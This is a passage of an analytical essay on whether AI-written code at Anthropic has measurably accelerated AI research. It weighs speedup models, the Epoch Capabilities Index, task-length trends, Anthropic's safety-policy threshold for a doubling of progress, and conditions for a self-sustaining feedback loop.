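But the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed because they trusted small tests too much and didn't start again when an approach failed, not because they lacked a great insight. Incremental research also requires judging when to trust a test and when to start again. The reply is more convincing for work with a clear score, such as making training code run faster, because the score shows the agent whether a change helped. Anthropic's agents had such a score when they outdid two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how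 much of the work at leading laboratories is of each kind.

Anthropic argues that research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments people can run and how quickly. If that is right, a shortage of good judgement slows research less, but a shortage of compute slows it more. Compute would then have the larger exponent in Greenblatt's rule. With exponents of 0.3 for researcher speed and 0.7 for compute, a researcher speedup of 2.83 makes R&D only 1.37 times as fast if compute stays the same.

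A laboratory could learn more by listing the changes that most improved its latest model and recording how it found each one. If most came from agents testing variations against a fixed metric, Anthropic's reply would be largely right. If most depended on a researcher doubting a good result or abandoning a plan, judgement would limit progress more. OpenAI could also separate its interventions that corrected a mistake in the code from those that changed the direction of the work.

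Researchers could also repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues but let the original authors advise the agent for ten minutes a day, a total of one hour over six days. If the agent then produced an acceptable paper, coding would have been the main thing slowing the authors down, and one person could supervise many such projects. If the authors had to redesign the experiments themselves, the agent would have saved them little more than their coding time.

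## Whether AI progress sped up as the share rose

Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's merged code in early 2025 and more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. If this made AI research much faster, measures that don't count code should show AI models improving faster over those months than before.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The points have no natural unit, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that ten times as much training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points. Better algorithms also raise the score by getting more out of the same compute.

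The best score on Epoch's index rose from 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), an average of 14 points a year. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, gives about 15 points a year since April 2024. The index's growth did speed up, by about 90%, but Epoch dates the change to April 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's merged code and Claude Code was still ten months from release.

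Scores of individual models can suggest that progress sped up later. The index rose 11.6 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 and 15.7 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. But if GPT-5's score had been two points higher, growth would have been faster in the first period. Also, OpenAI made all three models, so these figures might not reflect a speedup at Anthropic alone.

We can estimate how large a change in the index to look for. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a given level of capability takes a third as much training compute as the year before. They also cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Together, these two trends should raise the index by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has risen. If AI help had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would have grown ninefold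 a year, and the index would have risen about 7 points a year faster.

A full year at that pace would be easy to see in the index, but one quarter would add less than two points. The index is therefore fairly good evidence against a doubling that began in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about one that began in the summer of 2026.

### The length of tasks

Anthropic argues that AI models are improving at an accelerating rate. As evidence, it cites the length of the tasks they can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

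Its examples don't show progress speeding up further as Claude took over the coding. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and only three times in the second. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, which brings the two years closer together, at 3.9 and 3.6 doublings.

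Three models are too few to show a slowdown, and the test has since become less useful. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic's code output was rising steeply at about the same time, so task length is of little use for measuring progress when code output rose most.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling

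Anthropic also judges its own pace of progress. Its safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), set the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a sustained doubling of overall AI progress, counting only the part of the increase that AI help caused.

In April 2026, the Mythos Preview system card put Anthropic "well short of" such a doubling. It added that the acceleration was mostly in engineering execution rather than research judgement, as Kwa notes. In August, Anthropic's Risk Report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast, according to a report carried by the trading platform Webull. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not find a doubling either.

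The amended prospectus of 2 November, however, says that Anthropic could imminently meet the policy's definition, according to a passage quoted in Spanish in Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company based this on internal estimates and expectations about future models, not current ones. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that no current model had crossed the threshold, although the company was still evaluating data.

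Anthropic has reasons both to make this claim and to avoid it. It has to warn investors about risks in its prospectus, and crossing the threshold would be one. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads "closing the loop" (AI that improves AI) as the company's core business plan, so by giving the warning, Anthropic also advertises progress on that plan.

According to Infobae, Anthropic's data on the pace of progress arrive with a delay, so the company might detect an acceleration only after it has happened. UA.News adds that the company has initially missed significant accelerations in the past. Its September finding of "not yet" therefore partly reflects the pace of progress in the spring and early summer.

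METR judged in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. That could be right without Anthropic having crossed its threshold, because METR's figure covers the whole change in pace, including the effects of more staff and compute. If a year's growth in compute made progress 1.6 times as fast, AI would need to contribute only another 1.2-fold gain for the pace to double. But if research problems became harder at the same time, AI's contribution would have to be larger.

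### Forty-five times the code

Kwa's method fits the findings up to August. By this method, with no extra compute, Anthropic's code output multiples of 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second imply that R&D was about 1.6 and 1.8 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

The 45-fold figure for the third quarter is harder to reconcile with an overall R&D speedup below two. In the same model, it implies a researcher speedup of 6.7 and an overall speedup of about 2.85, though neither Kwa nor Anthropic made this calculation. For the overall speedup to stay below two, the 45 lines an engineer now contributes for each earlier one would have to be worth no more than about 12 of the old lines. Nate Rush's discounts for verbose and low-value code would leave the equivalent of 15 lines, and R&D would still be 2.1 times as fast.

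Changing any one of the assumptions can remove most or all of the conflict:

| Assumption | Overall speedup if all 45 lines have full value | How many old lines the 45 can be worth with a speedup below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: half the week on coding, σ = 1, exponents of 0.55 for researchers and 0.45 for compute | 2.85 | 12 |
| Code replaces other work less easily (σ = 0.5) | 2.05 | 29 |
| Code replaces other work more easily (σ = 2) | 3.96 | 10 |
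| Coding took a third of the week | 2.01 | 44 |
| Exponents of 0.3 for researchers and 0.7 for compute | 1.77 | All 45 |
| A third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which researchers don't speed up | 2.23 | 28 |

The last row may be the most relevant, because Anthropic's threshold refers to the overall pace of its AI progress. If that pace includes gains from training on more compute, as Greenblatt's estimate of total AI progress does, the code has to be discounted by a factor of only 1.6. Kwa's central guess about verbosity, a factor of 1.83, would be enough.

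The base case also assumes that coding agents don't take compute away from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If agents used a fifth of the compute that would otherwise go to experiments, the 2.85 would fall to about 2.6.

Differences in dates and definitions may explain some of the conflict. The 45-fold figure covers July to September, so most of that code came too late to affect a report published in August. A single fast quarter also might not count as a "sustained" doubling. If the prospectus counts more kinds of code than the earlier figure did, 45 is too high to use in the formula. The two results are close enough that Anthropic could plausibly be just below its threshold, but they don't fit well with it being "well short" of a doubling in the autumn.

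### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic published another measure, the R&D Automation Index, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it reaches the level Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise. By this measure, Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

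The index is much lower than the share of code because writing code is only part of leading a project. If a researcher chooses the question, designs the experiment, and interprets the result while Claude writes all the code, the share of AI-written code is 100%, but a person led the project. Anthropic's code share was already above 80% in May, so it had little room to rise over the summer, whereas the index could still show a large change in how people work.

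However, a rise in the index doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% of work that Claude led had previously taken 26% of people's time and now took none, this change alone would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller because people need time to supervise it.

Low-value work could also raise the index. If people lead 74 projects and Claude starts 26 that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, Claude leads 26% of the total, even though the original 74 go no faster.

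Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so their level is uncertain. A model might give Claude too much credit for work that a person had planned in a meeting, since the meeting doesn't appear in the session logs. If the ratings were biased by the same amount in February and August, the rise would still be informative. Outside researchers could check this by rating a random sample of the same work.

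### Why progress might look steady

The simplest explanation for the steady trend is that AI help has not sped up research much. Claude was probably writing about half of Anthropic's merged lines by October 2025, and the company's leaders were claiming far more, but neither benchmark measure shows a clear acceleration in the following months, as both should if the share measured research speed.

But research can also get faster without a visible change in the trend, partly because discoveries take time to reach released models. A laboratory that discovers a better training method in July may not release a model that uses it until the next year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time each round of the feedback loop takes as pivotal to how explosive AI progress can become. If each round takes months of training and testing, faster coding shortens only part of that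 time.

Another reason is that problems get harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose across a range of industries while each unit of effort produced less. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort has to triple every year just to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling.

A one-off doubling of effort would therefore speed up progress only until the problems became hard enough to offset it. In the long run, algorithms would be twice as efficient as they would have been without it, which is worth about 4.5 points on the Capabilities Index, or less than four months of progress at the recent rate. Researchers could be getting much more done even if a chart of the index still looked like a straight line with a small bump.

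AI help could also be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. A rise of 15 points a year requires the combined effect of better algorithms and more training compute to grow about tenfold:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency needed for 15 points a year |
|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 times | 5 times |

If training compute still grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress has been no faster than its historical rate. If compute growth has slowed to twofold a year, algorithmic progress must have sped up considerably. Cunningham and colleagues say that data on the training compute of models released since 2024 are scarce, so we can't tell from the index which row of the table is right.

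There is less sign that Anthropic needed AI to make up for a shortage of people. Its headcount rose from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae. That is about 2.7-fold a year, within the two- to threefold range that Cunningham and colleagues cite for leading laboratories in earlier years. However, many of the new employees may not do research.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

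Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue even with no further growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. Better models would then have to improve research by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the problems. In simplified form, their condition is

(growth in algorithmic efficiency / growth in research effort) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

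The 6.5 converts algorithmic efficiency into index points. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1 and their threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point.

The estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, comes from two comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. For the gain to be 15% per point, it would have to be more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

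In Anthropic's more recent polls, staff reported gains of about 12-fold, which would pass that mark if we took them literally. But if the internal model they were using scored more than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even a 12-fold gain would be less than 15% per point. Human work is also only one input to research, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

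The 15% is also uncertain. The paper cites a newer estimate from Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the required gain to about 7% per point, and the existing 9% would be enough. However, tenfold growth is probably too high for this calculation, because it would account for all of the index's recent rise without any contribution from larger training runs. The required gain could also be higher than 15%. Coding agents may have made research effort grow faster than threefold, and if it now grows fivefold while efficiency still triples, the required gain is about 23%.

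Even a strong feedback loop could weaken after a short period of fast growth. AI may be very good at improving one part of training until little is left to improve. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its efficiency. AI might also improve mainly at tasks with a clear score, and much less at the judgement that wider progress requires.

In a summary for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write that they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider their calibration a loose first draft, and are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

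The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in 2026. If he is right, models have been gaining points on the Capabilities Index without becoming much more useful for research, and the feedback loop is weak at the step where better models speed up research. Anthropic's data on open-ended coding problems suggest the opposite, since Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in six months, but the two companies measured different work.

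Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing quarterly figures for its "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. Infobae reports that the prospectus credits the loop with improving these multipliers, and the figures would measure algorithmic progress directly. If the multipliers grew threefold a year both before and after Claude took over the coding, the rising share would have had little effect on the pace of research. If growth rose from threefold to ninefold a year, the pace would have doubled, whatever the share of AI-written code, because ninefold growth equals two successive threefold gains.
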